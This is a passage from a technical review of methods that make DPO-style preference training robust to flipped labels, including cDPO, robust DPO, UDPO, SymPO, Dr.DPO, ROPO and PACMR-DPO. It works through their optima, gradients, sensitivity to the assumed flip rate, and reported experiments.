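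We can find what cDPO learns by averaging its loss over the recorded labels. cDPO puts 80% of the weight on y_a when the label favors y_a, which happens 74% of the time, and 20% when the label favors y_b, which happens the other 26%. The average loss is smallest when σ(u) equals the average weight on y_a, which is 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The recorded labels already contain the noise, so smoothing in effect applies the noise a second time.

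Backward correction subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it. Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, uses

[(1 − ε) ℓ(v) − ε ℓ(−v)] / (1 − 2ε).

The same averaging gives σ(u) = (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26)/0.6 = 0.9, the clean preference.

Forward correction adds the noise to the model's prediction and compares the result with the recorded label:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(v) + ε σ(−v)].

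This is the log loss for the noisy label, so its average is smallest when the mixed prediction is 0.74, which happens at σ(u) = 0.9. FA-DPO uses this loss with a separate ε(z) for each pair, estimated from features such as length.

Reweighting multiplies the DPO loss by a positive weight, g0 for records with label 0 and g1 for records with label 1. Qu and colleagues show that the best margin is then logit q + log(g0/g1). It matches the clean margin only if the ratio of weights equals the clean odds divided by the noisy odds:

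g0/g1 = [η/(1 − η)] / [q/(1 − q)].

Here the clean odds are 9 and the noisy odds are 2.85, so the ratio is 3.16. A developer could give labels for y_a a weight of 1 and labels for y_b a weight of 0.316. Only the ratio of the weights affects the pair's optimum, but their size determines how much the pair counts relative to others. However, the formula requires η(z), which training is supposed to find. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by using meta-learning to learn the weights during training.

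| Method | Loss on a record | Learned preference for y_a | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ℓ(v) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | (1 − ε) ℓ(v) + ε ℓ(−v) | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO (backward) | [(1 − ε) ℓ(v) − ε ℓ(−v)] / (1 − 2ε) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Forward correction | −log[(1 − ε) σ(v) + ε σ(−v)] | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Reweighting | g0 ℓ(v) or g1 ℓ(v), with g0/g1 = 3.16 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

In most experiments, smoothing is a poor correction for DPO. Cho and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback without adding label flips and compared cDPO with plain DPO on seven benchmarks. cDPO had a win rate below 50% in 18 of the 21 cases. They also tested a method called rDPO, but they cite a different paper for it than the one that introduced robust DPO, so we can infer little about robust DPO from its results.

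### Why robust DPO is unbiased

Robust DPO is unbiased in the sense that its loss, averaged over the noise, equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for the clean label and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite one. The dataset records the clean label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite label with probability ε. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε for now, the average loss is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ′ − εℓ] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ = (1 − 2ε)ℓ.

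The ℓ′ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ. The proof doesn't depend on the form of ℓ, so the same correction works for other preference losses, such as hinge or squared loss.

Training only requires the loss to have its minimum in the right place, and Xu and colleagues prove that the forward-corrected loss does when the flip probabilities are known. Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote down this loss but set it aside as biased, because its average differs from the clean loss (0.57 against 0.33 at the optimum in the example).

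The unbiased loss varies a lot from record to record. At σ(u) = 0.9, the DPO loss on a clean label y_a is about 0.1. Robust DPO gives a loss of about −0.6 if the recorded label is correct and 3.0 if it is flipped. These average to 0.1 only over many records. The gap between the two losses is v/(1 − 2ε), so it grows quickly as ε approaches ½.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) also appears in the error bound. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the trained model falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

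(1/(1 − 2ε)) √(d/n),

where d is the number of model parameters and n is the number of pairs. Compared with clean labels, the bound is 1.67 times larger at ε = 0.2, 5 times larger at 0.4 and 10 times larger at 0.45. Offsetting this takes about 2.8, 25 and 100 times as many pairs.

The bound assumes that the developer knows ε, that the parameters are bounded, and that the reference model's responses cover the relevant features well. It applies to log-linear models, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. For neural networks, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the parameter error has an extra term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The factor is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm noise does in a real language model.

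In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO, which smooths the labels. When they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the averages were 0.94 with the robust loss, 0.78 with the standard loss and 0.87 with the smoothed loss. Smoothing therefore helped reward modelling here, although it hurt DPO.

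This was a favourable test because the classifier determined every clean label, so all clean preferences were 0 or 1 and a correction couldn't make a margin too large. The gains were smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferences vary. With an assumed rate of 0.1, robust DPO improved a Llama-2-7B model's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

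### How hard each loss pushes

The methods also differ in how strongly each record affects training. The gradient weight measures how fast the loss falls as v increases, so a positive weight pushes the model towards the recorded winner. Writing p for σ(v), the weights at ε = 0.2 are:

| Method | Gradient weight | v = −4 | v = 0 | v = 2.2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
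| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Forward correction | (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p] | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

cDPO and robust DPO only shift the DPO weight by a constant, because ℓ(−v) − ℓ(v) = v. cDPO is plain DPO with a penalty of εv on the margin, and robust DPO is plain DPO with a bonus of εv/(1 − 2ε). Chowdhury and colleagues point out that robust DPO pushes harder than DPO on every record, including the flipped ones. It still moves in the right direction on average, since most labels are correct.

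When training starts, every margin v is 0, and forward correction and cDPO both have weight ½ − ε. As the margins grow, the forward weight falls towards zero but stays positive, while the cDPO weight turns negative once v exceeds 1.39, so training then lowers the margin. Robust DPO starts with a weight 1.67 times that of DPO, so comparing the two at the same learning rate may partly measure the effect of larger training steps. Optimisers that rescale their updates, such as Adam, should remove much of this difference.

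Forward correction gives very little weight to labels that contradict a confident model. At v = −4, the weight is about a twentieth of DPO's. This limits the damage from flipped labels, but it also makes it hard for correct labels to correct the model when it is confidently wrong. RE-PO has the same gradient if we treat 1 − ρ_k as the flip rate.

If a pair has its own estimated ε(z), the forward weight can change sign. Xu and colleagues note that it is zero at ε(z) = ½ and negative above that, where training pushes towards the recorded loser. In the earlier length example, FA-DPO assigned pairs of 800-word answers a flip probability of 0.73, which gives a weight of −0.23 at v = 0. This reversal comes from having an estimate for each pair, although Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage over robust DPO. Robust DPO with ε = 0.73 would also push towards the recorded loser.

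The reversal can do serious harm if the estimate is wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer y_a and the true flip rate is 0.2, so q = 0.74. If the estimated flip rate is 0.6, forward correction drives the margin towards minus infinity, as if y_a were the worse response.

### Pairs with a single label

Backward correction can fail even when ε is exactly right. Suppose a pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit that pair separately. At ε = 0.2, the robust DPO loss is ℓ(v) − v/3, where v is the margin. The loss falls from −0.95 at v = 3 to −10 at v = 30 and has no lower bound. The gradient weight never falls below one third, so training keeps increasing the margin.

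Backward correction relies on opposing labels to stop this, and a pair with only one label has none. In a large group of similar pairs, the 26% of labels for y_b balance the 74% for y_a at a learned preference of 0.9.

For a single label, forward correction also has its optimum at an infinite margin, but its loss stays between −log(1 − ε) = 0.22 and −log ε = 1.61. Its weight at v = 4 is only 0.01, so by then the margin grows very slowly. Reweighting has no finite optimum either, because it only scales a loss that keeps falling as the margin grows. cDPO has a finite optimum at v = logit(1 − ε) = 1.39. This finite optimum may explain why smoothing sometimes helps a model that would otherwise memorise its labels, even though cDPO's optimum on the full distribution is too small.

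In DPO, the margin can grow without limit only if the recorded loser's probability approaches zero, because the recorded winner's probability can't exceed 1. If the label was flipped, the response whose probability approaches zero is the better one.

Sharing parameters between pairs helps, but a small group may not be enough. Suppose ten similar pairs with q = 0.74 share one margin. About half the time, at least eight of the ten labels favour y_a, which makes the corrected preference at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1. The corrected preference reaches 1 about 10% of the time with 100 pairs and almost never with 1,000.

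Large models trained on single labels therefore need something else to limit the margins. The theory behind robust DPO assumes bounded parameters. In practice, a developer can use a short training run, a low learning rate or early stopping. With the correct ε, robust DPO's expected loss equals the clean DPO loss, which is always positive, so if the average training loss stays below zero, the model is probably memorising labels or the assumed flip rate is too high.

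### The cost of a wrong flip rate

With an assumed flip rate ε̂, robust DPO and forward correction both learn (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), provided that this is between 0 and 1. For q = 0.74 and a true rate of 0.2:

| Assumed rate | Corrected preference | Corrected margin | cDPO's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.740 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.692 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.644 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.620 |
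| 0.30 | 1.10 | no finite value | 0.596 |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves some of the noise uncorrected, but the result is still closer to the clean preference than with plain DPO. Overestimating it does more harm. Assuming a rate of 0.25 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 49 to 1, and assuming 0.30 implies a preference probability of 1.10, which is impossible. In that case the robust DPO loss has no lower bound, even with unlimited labels.

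Forward correction also has no finite optimum at 0.30, though its loss stays finite. Its prediction for the noisy label can't exceed 0.70, so training keeps increasing the margin to get as close as possible to 0.74. The error is hard to detect from held-out labels, because the average log loss approaches 0.577, barely above the minimum of 0.573.

The stronger the clean preference, the less ε̂ can exceed ε before the optimum becomes infinite. For a pair where a share η > 1/2 of people prefer y_a, the optimal margin is finite only if ε̂ exceeds ε by less than (1 − η)(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.06 for η = 0.9 and 0.006 for η = 0.99. Almost any overestimate therefore makes the optimal margin infinite for near-unanimous pairs, so a developer who is unsure of the noise rate should choose a value near the low end of the plausible range.

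Even the correct average flip rate can be wrong for individual pairs. Suppose the true preference probability η is 0.9 for all pairs, but half have a flip rate of 0.05 and half have a flip rate of 0.35. The noisy probabilities are then 0.86 and 0.62. Correcting both with the average rate of 0.2 gives 1.10, which is not a valid probability, and 0.70, which is still too low. This may be one reason robust DPO did worse than plain DPO when Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels according to features of the pairs.

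### Correcting for two flip rates

When the two labels flip at different rates, the clean preference is η = (q − ε1)/(1 − ε0 − ε1), as shown earlier. To recover it, forward correction predicts a recorded label of 0 with probability (1 − ε0)σ(u) + ε1σ(−u). Backward correction uses one loss for each recorded label:

- label 0: [(1 − ε1) ℓ(u) − ε0 ℓ(−u)] / (1 − ε0 − ε1)
- label 1: [(1 − ε0) ℓ(−u) − ε1 ℓ(u)] / (1 − ε0 − ε1)

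In the earlier example of position bias, ε0 = 0.05, ε1 = 0.35 and η = 0.4, which gave q = 0.59. The two-rate correction gives (0.59 − 0.35)/0.6 = 0.4, the true value of η. A single-rate correction with the average of 0.2 gives 0.65, which is further from 0.4 than the uncorrected 0.59. Swapping the two rates gives 0.9.

The developer therefore has to know which response each rate applies to. For position bias, this means knowing which response the rater saw first.

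An error in the difference between the two flip rates can also create a preference where none exists. If people are evenly split on a pair and both labels flip 20% of the time, q is 0.5. A developer who assumes ε0 = 0.15 and ε1 = 0.25 gets a corrected preference of 0.42 instead of 0.5, even though the assumed rates average to the correct 20%.

### UDPO and the claim that overestimates are safe

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose two losses, UDPO for DPO and URM for reward models. They first derive a formula that converts a margin m learned from noisy labels into the clean margin:

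log[(e^m − a) / (1 − a e^m)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.2, a is 0.25, and the formula converts the noisy margin of 1.05 into 2.20. Wang and colleagues then invert the formula and substitute it into the DPO loss, so that training learns the clean margin directly. After dropping a constant, this gives

−log[(e^v + a) / (e^v + 1)].

UDPO's loss is forward correction written differently. Forward correction's mixed prediction, (1 − ε)σ(v) + εσ(−v), equals (1 − ε)(e^v + a)/(e^v + 1), where a = ε/(1 − ε), and the factor 1 − ε adds only a constant to the loss. UDPO therefore uses the same loss that Chowdhury and colleagues decided not to use in 2024, which is also the FA-DPO loss with one flip rate for all pairs.

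Wang and colleagues treat the assumed flip rate, a, as a hyperparameter and tune it, without knowing or estimating the true rate. They argue that a doesn't have to be accurate because the loss has what they call downward compatibility, meaning that training still reaches the clean optimum if a is at least as high as the true rate. The lay summary of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* likewise claims that a model can learn true human preferences even if developers overestimate the noise.

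The proof assumes that every clean preference is unanimous. The correct margin is then infinite, and overestimating the rate also gives an infinite margin, so the error does no harm. The claim fails when preferences vary. In the running example, an assumed rate of 0.3 gives an infinite margin, but the correct margin is 2.20. If the assumed rate is 0.4, every pair with q above 0.6 gets an infinite margin, so training no longer distinguishes a mild preference from a strong one.

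Wang and colleagues illustrate the property by training on a single simulated pair with 20% or 40% noise, but that pair's clean preference is also unanimous. They extend the claim to flip rates that differ between pairs, arguing that it is enough to assume a single rate at or above the highest true rate. The extension has the same limitation, though the model may still learn which response most people prefer, as long as no pair's true flip rate exceeds ½.

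Tuning the assumed flip rate a also doesn't provide an estimate of the noise. Wang and colleagues tested a version of UDPO that they rescaled so that its largest gradient weight is always 1. On Anthropic's dialogue data, this version worked best with a large a whether they had flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. As a approaches ½, the rescaled loss approaches a constant minus 4σ(v), which no longer depends on the flip rate.

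Their experiments compare several of the losses. GPT-5 judged each trained model against the model before preference training. The first two columns below show win rates averaged over a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, each with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped. The last two columns are for UltraFeedback.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback |
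|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| cDPO | 70.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 55.1 |
| Robust DPO | 84.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 | 60.6 |

The order fits the margins derived above, with cDPO below DPO and both corrections above DPO. However, removing noise may not explain all of the gain. On the summarisation data, UDPO with 40% of labels flipped gave Llama-3.2-3B a win rate of 77.2%, compared with 72.2% for plain DPO without added flips. Errors in the original labels could account for some of this difference, but larger margins or better-tuned training may also have helped. By contrast, Nishimori and colleagues found almost no difference between plain DPO and robust DPO given the exact injected noise rate.

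Wang and colleagues tested reward models by having each choose the best of 20 responses. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with either smoothing or backward correction, and 79.4% with URM. This test depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, and uniform noise below ½ doesn't change which of two responses most labels favour. URM's advantage therefore probably comes mainly from how it learns from a limited number of noisy labels, for example by giving little weight to those that contradict a confident model.

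## Can training be corrected without estimating the noise?

The corrections above need a flip rate, and overestimating it can do more harm than not correcting. Some methods work without a flip rate, by using a loss that noise affects less or by giving less weight to labels that look wrong. Most of these methods still have a tuning parameter whose best value depends on the noise.

### Symmetric losses

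Let ℓ(v) now be any loss on the margin v in favour of the recorded winner. The loss is symmetric if the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(v) + ℓ(−v) = K.

The DPO loss, ℓ(v) = −log σ(v), isn't symmetric because ℓ(v) + ℓ(−v) changes with v, from 1.39 at v = 0 to 4.04 at v = 4. The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(v), is symmetric because the same sum is 1 for every v.

Suppose every label flips with probability ε. If the loss on the clean label is ℓ, the loss on the opposite label is K − ℓ, so the average over the noise is

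(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(K − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + εK.

For ε below ½, the noise multiplies the loss by a positive number and adds a constant. Neither changes which model has the lowest average loss, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. Nishimori and colleagues prove this for reward models. They extend it to two flip rates using the lemma discussed earlier, so the extension also requires the display order to be random.

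If the flip rate varies between pairs, the factor 1 − 2ε(z) varies too, and noisier pairs get less weight. A model that could fit each pair separately would still have the same optimum, but a real model's fit would favour the pairs with cleaner labels. Nishimori and colleagues leave this kind of noise to future work.

Symmetric losses are harder to optimise because almost none are convex. If ℓ(v) is convex, so is ℓ(−v). But symmetry makes ℓ(−v) equal to K − ℓ(v), which is concave, so a convex symmetric loss must be a straight line. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − v, is such a line, but it has no lower bound. The sigmoid loss is bounded, but its gradient weight is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which falls from 0.25 at v = 0 to only 0.02 at v = −4, so, like forward correction, it does little to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

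### The loss of preference strength

For a pair with noisy label probability q, the average sigmoid loss is

q − (2q − 1)σ(u).

In the running example, the expected loss is 0.9 − 0.8σ(u) with clean labels and 0.74 − 0.48σ(u) with noisy ones. Both are lowest at σ(u) = 1, where the margin is infinite, although the correct preference is 0.9. A pair with η = 0.55 also gets σ(u) = 1. Liang and colleagues prove that the optimum is always 0 or 1, depending on which response most people prefer.

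The sigmoid loss therefore recovers only which response is preferred, and uniform noise below ½ does not change that. In DPO, the infinite margin drives the losing response's probability towards zero, even if 45% of people prefer that response. Liang and colleagues suggest that softer preferences could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

The sigmoid loss also contains an implicit noise rate. Up to scale, it is the limit of UDPO as the assumed flip rate approaches ½, so using it amounts to assuming that the labels are almost pure noise.

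Nishimori and colleagues prove that a trained model has a higher average true reward than the reference model if its implicit rewards rank all responses in the same order as the true reward. For DPO-style training, the improvement equals the covariance between the true reward and the ratio π/π_ref, measured over the reference model's responses. This covariance is positive if the ratio rises with the true reward.

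This is a modest guarantee, since any improvement satisfies it, and it assumes unlimited data. It also doesn't clearly favour symmetric losses. Since uniform noise below ½ doesn't reverse preferences, an ideal model trained with plain DPO also prefers the right response in every pair. The advantage of a symmetric loss is clearer for models that can't fit every pair. Under a symmetric loss, the best such model is the same for noisy and clean labels, which may not be true under the DPO loss.

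### SymPO's experiments

SymPO, a method by Nishimori and colleagues, applies a symmetric loss to the DPO margin v. They tested the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at v = −1 to 0 at v = 1 and is constant outside that range.

They first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where a higher digit has a higher reward. With no flipped labels, accuracy was 89.8% for the logistic loss that DPO uses, 91.2% for the sigmoid loss and 92.2% for the ramp loss. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 58.3%, 68.8% and 70.8%, respectively. The unhinged loss started lower, at 77.7%, and fell to 61.6%. Training lasted 100 epochs, so memorisation may explain much of the drop in accuracy with the logistic loss.

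Their language-model experiment, described earlier for robust DPO, also included SymPO. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 20,000 pairs from each dataset, had these win rates in per cent:

| Loss | Anthropic HH, no flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

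The sigmoid loss was better than DPO throughout, but about half of its lead was there without added flips. On UltraFeedback, it led by 3.0 points with no added flips and by 5.2 with 40%. The 3.0-point lead could come from natural errors in the labels or from a benefit of the loss unrelated to noise. The results are averages over ten random seeds for generating responses, so they don't show how much separate training runs would vary. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Nishimori and colleagues claim only "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods when noise is high.

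### Dr.DPO and its parameter β′

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, keep the DPO loss but give less weight to records that the model finds unlikely. Their method, Dr.DPO, minimises

−β′ log(average of σ(v)^(1/β′)),

which gives each record a weight proportional to σ(v)^(1/β′). In their example, the model gives one recorded label a probability of about 0.90 and another 0.37. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0. With the default β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58, and as β′ grows they approach 1, which is plain DPO.

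Dr. DPO's formula uses the reweighting of the data, among those close to the original, that gives the model the lowest loss. This makes the method optimistic, which makes sense if the labels that fit badly are mostly errors. Wu and colleagues instead describe it as optimising against the worst case, and the "Dr" stands for "distributionally robustifying".

At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr.DPO's loss is −log of the average σ(v), so it has the same optimum as SymPO with the sigmoid loss. Both methods push every margin towards infinity.

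When β′ is above 1, the optimum is finite:

u = (β′/(β′ − 1)) logit q.

Setting β′ = 2 doubles the noisy margin from 1.05 to 2.09, close to the correct 2.20. But if the labels had no noise, it would double the correct margin to 4.39. No single value corrects every pair. At a flip rate of 0.2, a pair with η close to ½ needs a β′ of about 1/(2ε), or 2.5, while a pair with η = 0.9 needs 1.9. By the same formula, the default of 1 fits a flip rate of ½.

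The method therefore replaces an explicit noise rate with a parameter, β′, that depends on it. Wu and colleagues find that the best β′ falls as they flip more labels, as the formula predicts. They recommend the default value because it usually works without tuning, but acknowledge that some applications may need a search for a better one.

Dr.DPO was tested by training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, accuracy on the test labels fell from 63.6% to 55.2% for DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% for Dr.DPO. Dr.DPO was more accurate at every noise level, but it lost almost as much accuracy as DPO. Over the same range, Dr.DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Dr.DPO's rise is hard to explain by resistance to noise alone.

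### ROPO: a mixed loss and a filter

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines the DPO loss with the sigmoid loss and then removes suspicious records. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

−log σ(v) + α(1 − σ(v)),

with α = 14 in their main experiments. Setting the average gradient for a pair to zero gives

σ(u) = q + α(2q − 1)σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

For q = 0.74 and α = 14, the solution is σ(u) = 0.965, which is too high. The α that gives the clean preference under symmetric noise is

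α = ε / [(1 − 2ε) η(1 − η)].

This is 3.7 for η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, and zero without noise. An α of 14 would be right for a pair with η = 0.9 only if the flip rate were about 0.36. Liang and colleagues find that performance changes little for α between 6 and 30, with smaller values working better for dialogue and larger ones for summaries.

The filter depends more directly on an assumption about the amount of noise. After each round of training, ROPO drops a fixed share of the records, those with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues recommend 20%, partly because they take the noise in preference data to be between 20 and 30%. As the first section explained, that range comes largely from rates of disagreement between raters. If a dataset has no errors and η = 0.9 for every pair, 10% of the labels record a minority preference. A filter that drops 20% would probably remove most of these first,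 and the remaining labels would look nearly unanimous. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too much or too little.

To avoid losing the prompts it drops, ROPO samples new responses to them from the model being trained. It pairs these with the original responses, labels each original as the winner without checking that it is better, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss for each prompt.

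In a test on Reddit summaries with artificial flips, 60% of the records with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when the model used the DPO loss. The filter can therefore find many random errors, but it also removes many records whose labels had not been flipped.

Liang and colleagues also tested the components separately on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 82.7% for DPO, 86.3% with the new loss, 88.1% with the filter added and 87.7% with the new responses as well. The loss therefore added about twice as much as the filter, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective component. The full method's lead over DPO was much larger on Reddit summaries, where Mistral-7B reached 75.8% with 40% flips, compared with 49.6% for DPO. It also led by 16 points with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take that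 16-point lead as evidence that the original data contain many errors, but some of it may come from the extra rounds of training and the new responses.

### PACMR-DPO's two-level problem

Qu and colleagues try to learn the weights instead of fixing a formula for them. They start from an ideal problem with two levels:

1. At the inner level, train the model on noisy labels, with weight g0(z) for records that favour y_a and g1(z) for records that favour y_b.
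2. At the outer level, choose the weights for which the trained model has the lowest DPO loss on clean labels.

The best weights provably recover the clean optimum. As shown earlier, the inner level gives a margin of logit q + log(g0/g1). The outer loss is lowest when this margin equals logit η, and some choice of weights always makes them equal, so the best weights produce that margin.

The proof assumes that the model can fit each pair separately and that the clean set covers every kind of pair in the training data. More importantly, η appears in the outer loss. The clean labels supply the missing information, and a developer with enough of them to cover every pair could train on them directly. Qu and colleagues describe the theorem as an idealised statement about what reweighting can achieve, not a rule for setting the weights.

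### The weight network

In practice, a small neural network sets the weights. For each record, it receives the margin v and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, then outputs two numbers, a and b. The weight is

g = σ(av + b).

Qu and colleagues include the reward sum because it may reflect the overall quality of the responses and provide some information about how noisy the pair is. Swapping the label reverses the sign of the margin v but leaves the sum unchanged, so the margin provides the direct evidence that a label is wrong. The trained networks mostly give higher weights to records with larger margins.

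For symmetric noise, if v is the correct clean margin, setting a = 1 and b = logit(1 − ε) gives the ideal weights, because g is then the probability that the recorded label is correct. In the running example, b is 1.39, and the weights are 0.97 for labels that favour y_a and 0.31 for labels that favour y_b. Their ratio is 3.16, the value found in the previous section.

The gradient is also the same as in forward correction, up to a constant factor, when a and b are chosen this way and the weights are held constant during each update. Learning b is therefore much like learning the flip rate. Qu and colleagues start the network at a = 1 and b = 0, which corresponds to a flip rate of ½ and gives the same gradient as the sigmoid loss.

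### Back-translation instead of clean labels

Since clean labels are usually missing, PACMR-DPO changes the outer level. It uses machine translation to turn a prompt into Chinese and back into English, leaves the two responses unchanged, and rewards the model for preferring the same response under both versions of the prompt. Each update of the weight network works as follows:

1. Compute the weights for a batch of noisy records and make a trial update of the language model.
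2. Take another batch from the noisy data and ignore its labels.
3. Let the updated model predict which response is better under the original prompt. Keep the pair only if the model gives one response a probability of at least 0.6.
4. Treat that prediction as the label, and compute the DPO loss under the back-translated prompt.
5. Change the weight network so that the trial update would have lowered this loss.
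6. Recompute the weights and make the real update.

A record gains weight in step 5 if training on it would also make the model's predictions more consistent. An exact calculation would require differentiating through the trial update, which takes a lot of memory. Qu and colleagues instead move the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the consistency loss and measure how each record's own loss changes. They train only a small set of added parameters, which keeps the computation manageable, and update the weight network once every ten steps.

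### Why consistency can't replace clean labels

The theorem doesn't apply to this version, because the outer loss no longer contains η. A model that prefers the wrong response under both versions of a prompt has a low consistency loss. Reversing the sign of every margin would leave the loss unchanged, because the predicted labels would reverse too. A model that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent, since back-translating the prompt doesn't change the length of either response.

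Consistency doesn't recover preference strength either. The loss keeps falling as the margins under both prompts grow in the same direction, so minimizing it doesn't stop the margins at 2.20.

Qu and colleagues tested the consistency signal with models trained by DPO on the original data, with no labels flipped. On Reddit summaries (the TL;DR dataset), the model preferred the same response under both prompts for 94.1% of the pairs that passed the 0.6 threshold, but its prediction matched the dataset's label for only 82.7% of them. If we take the dataset's labels as correct, at least 11% of these pairs were consistent and wrong. On Anthropic's dialogue data (HH), agreement between prompts was 97.2% and accuracy was 75.6%, so at least 21% were consistent and wrong. Some of the labels the models disagreed with may be errors or minority preferences. But a model trained on flipped labels would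 probably make more mistakes than these did.

Consistency may still help against random flips. A model can fit a randomly flipped label only by memorising details of that record, and rewording the prompt may remove some of those details. The labels also favour the right response on average, despite the noise. A bias that affects many similar pairs is harder to handle, as it is for PLC-DPO.

### PACMR-DPO's experiments

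Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on both datasets with 20, 30 and 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a plain DPO model. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table shows wins minus losses against DPO, in percentage points. Robust DPO received the exact injected flip rate, and Dr.DPO used β′ = 1.

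| Method | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 30% | TL;DR 40% | HH 20% | HH 30% | HH 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| Fixed weights σ(v) | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| PACMR-DPO | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 41.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 22.9 |

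PACMR-DPO did better than robust DPO and Dr.DPO in all six settings, though some of the gaps are small. With 800 prompts, each result has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, and the published training settings list a single seed.

The comparison with fixed weights is the most informative because it shows what the weight network adds. Learned weights beat fixed weights by 13 points on TL;DR with 40% flips and by 11 points on HH with 30% flips. In the other four settings, the difference was at most 4 points in either direction. Fixed weights and Dr.DPO had almost identical results on TL;DR, as expected, because their gradients differ only in scale.

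The advantage also depends on the confidence threshold. With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 lowered PACMR-DPO's lead over DPO from 47.6 to 34.3 points, well below the result for fixed weights. Qu and colleagues compared three thresholds in these same tests and chose 0.60 as a compromise. A developer without clean labels would have to choose the threshold some other way.

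The weights separate flipped labels from the rest, but less well as noise increases. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones, a gap of 0.38. The gap fell to 0.30 with 30% flips and 0.15 with 40%. On HH it was 0.15, 0.14 and 0.02. At the highest noise level on HH, the average weights were nearly the same (0.52 and 0.50), yet PACMR-DPO still led DPO by 24 points. Little of that lead can come from giving flipped labels less weight on average. Dr.DPO and robust DPO also did about as well as PACMR-DPO there.

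The last row of the table shows a version closer to the theorem. It uses the same weight network but computes the outer loss on separate pairs, 256 for TL;DR and 512 for HH. Qu and colleagues cleaned these pairs by checking the labels with three language models and reversing those that all three marked wrong. This version was slightly better than PACMR-DPO on TL;DR with 40% flips and slightly worse or about equal elsewhere.

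Qu and colleagues conclude that consistency can substitute for clean labels when none are available, and suggest that the clean sets may have been too small to be representative. A few hundred labels are far fewer than the theorem requires. But if clean labels improve the result so little, the gains of both versions may come mostly from giving less weight to labels that contradict the model, which fixed weights also do.

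## How can a noise estimate be checked when there are no clean labels?

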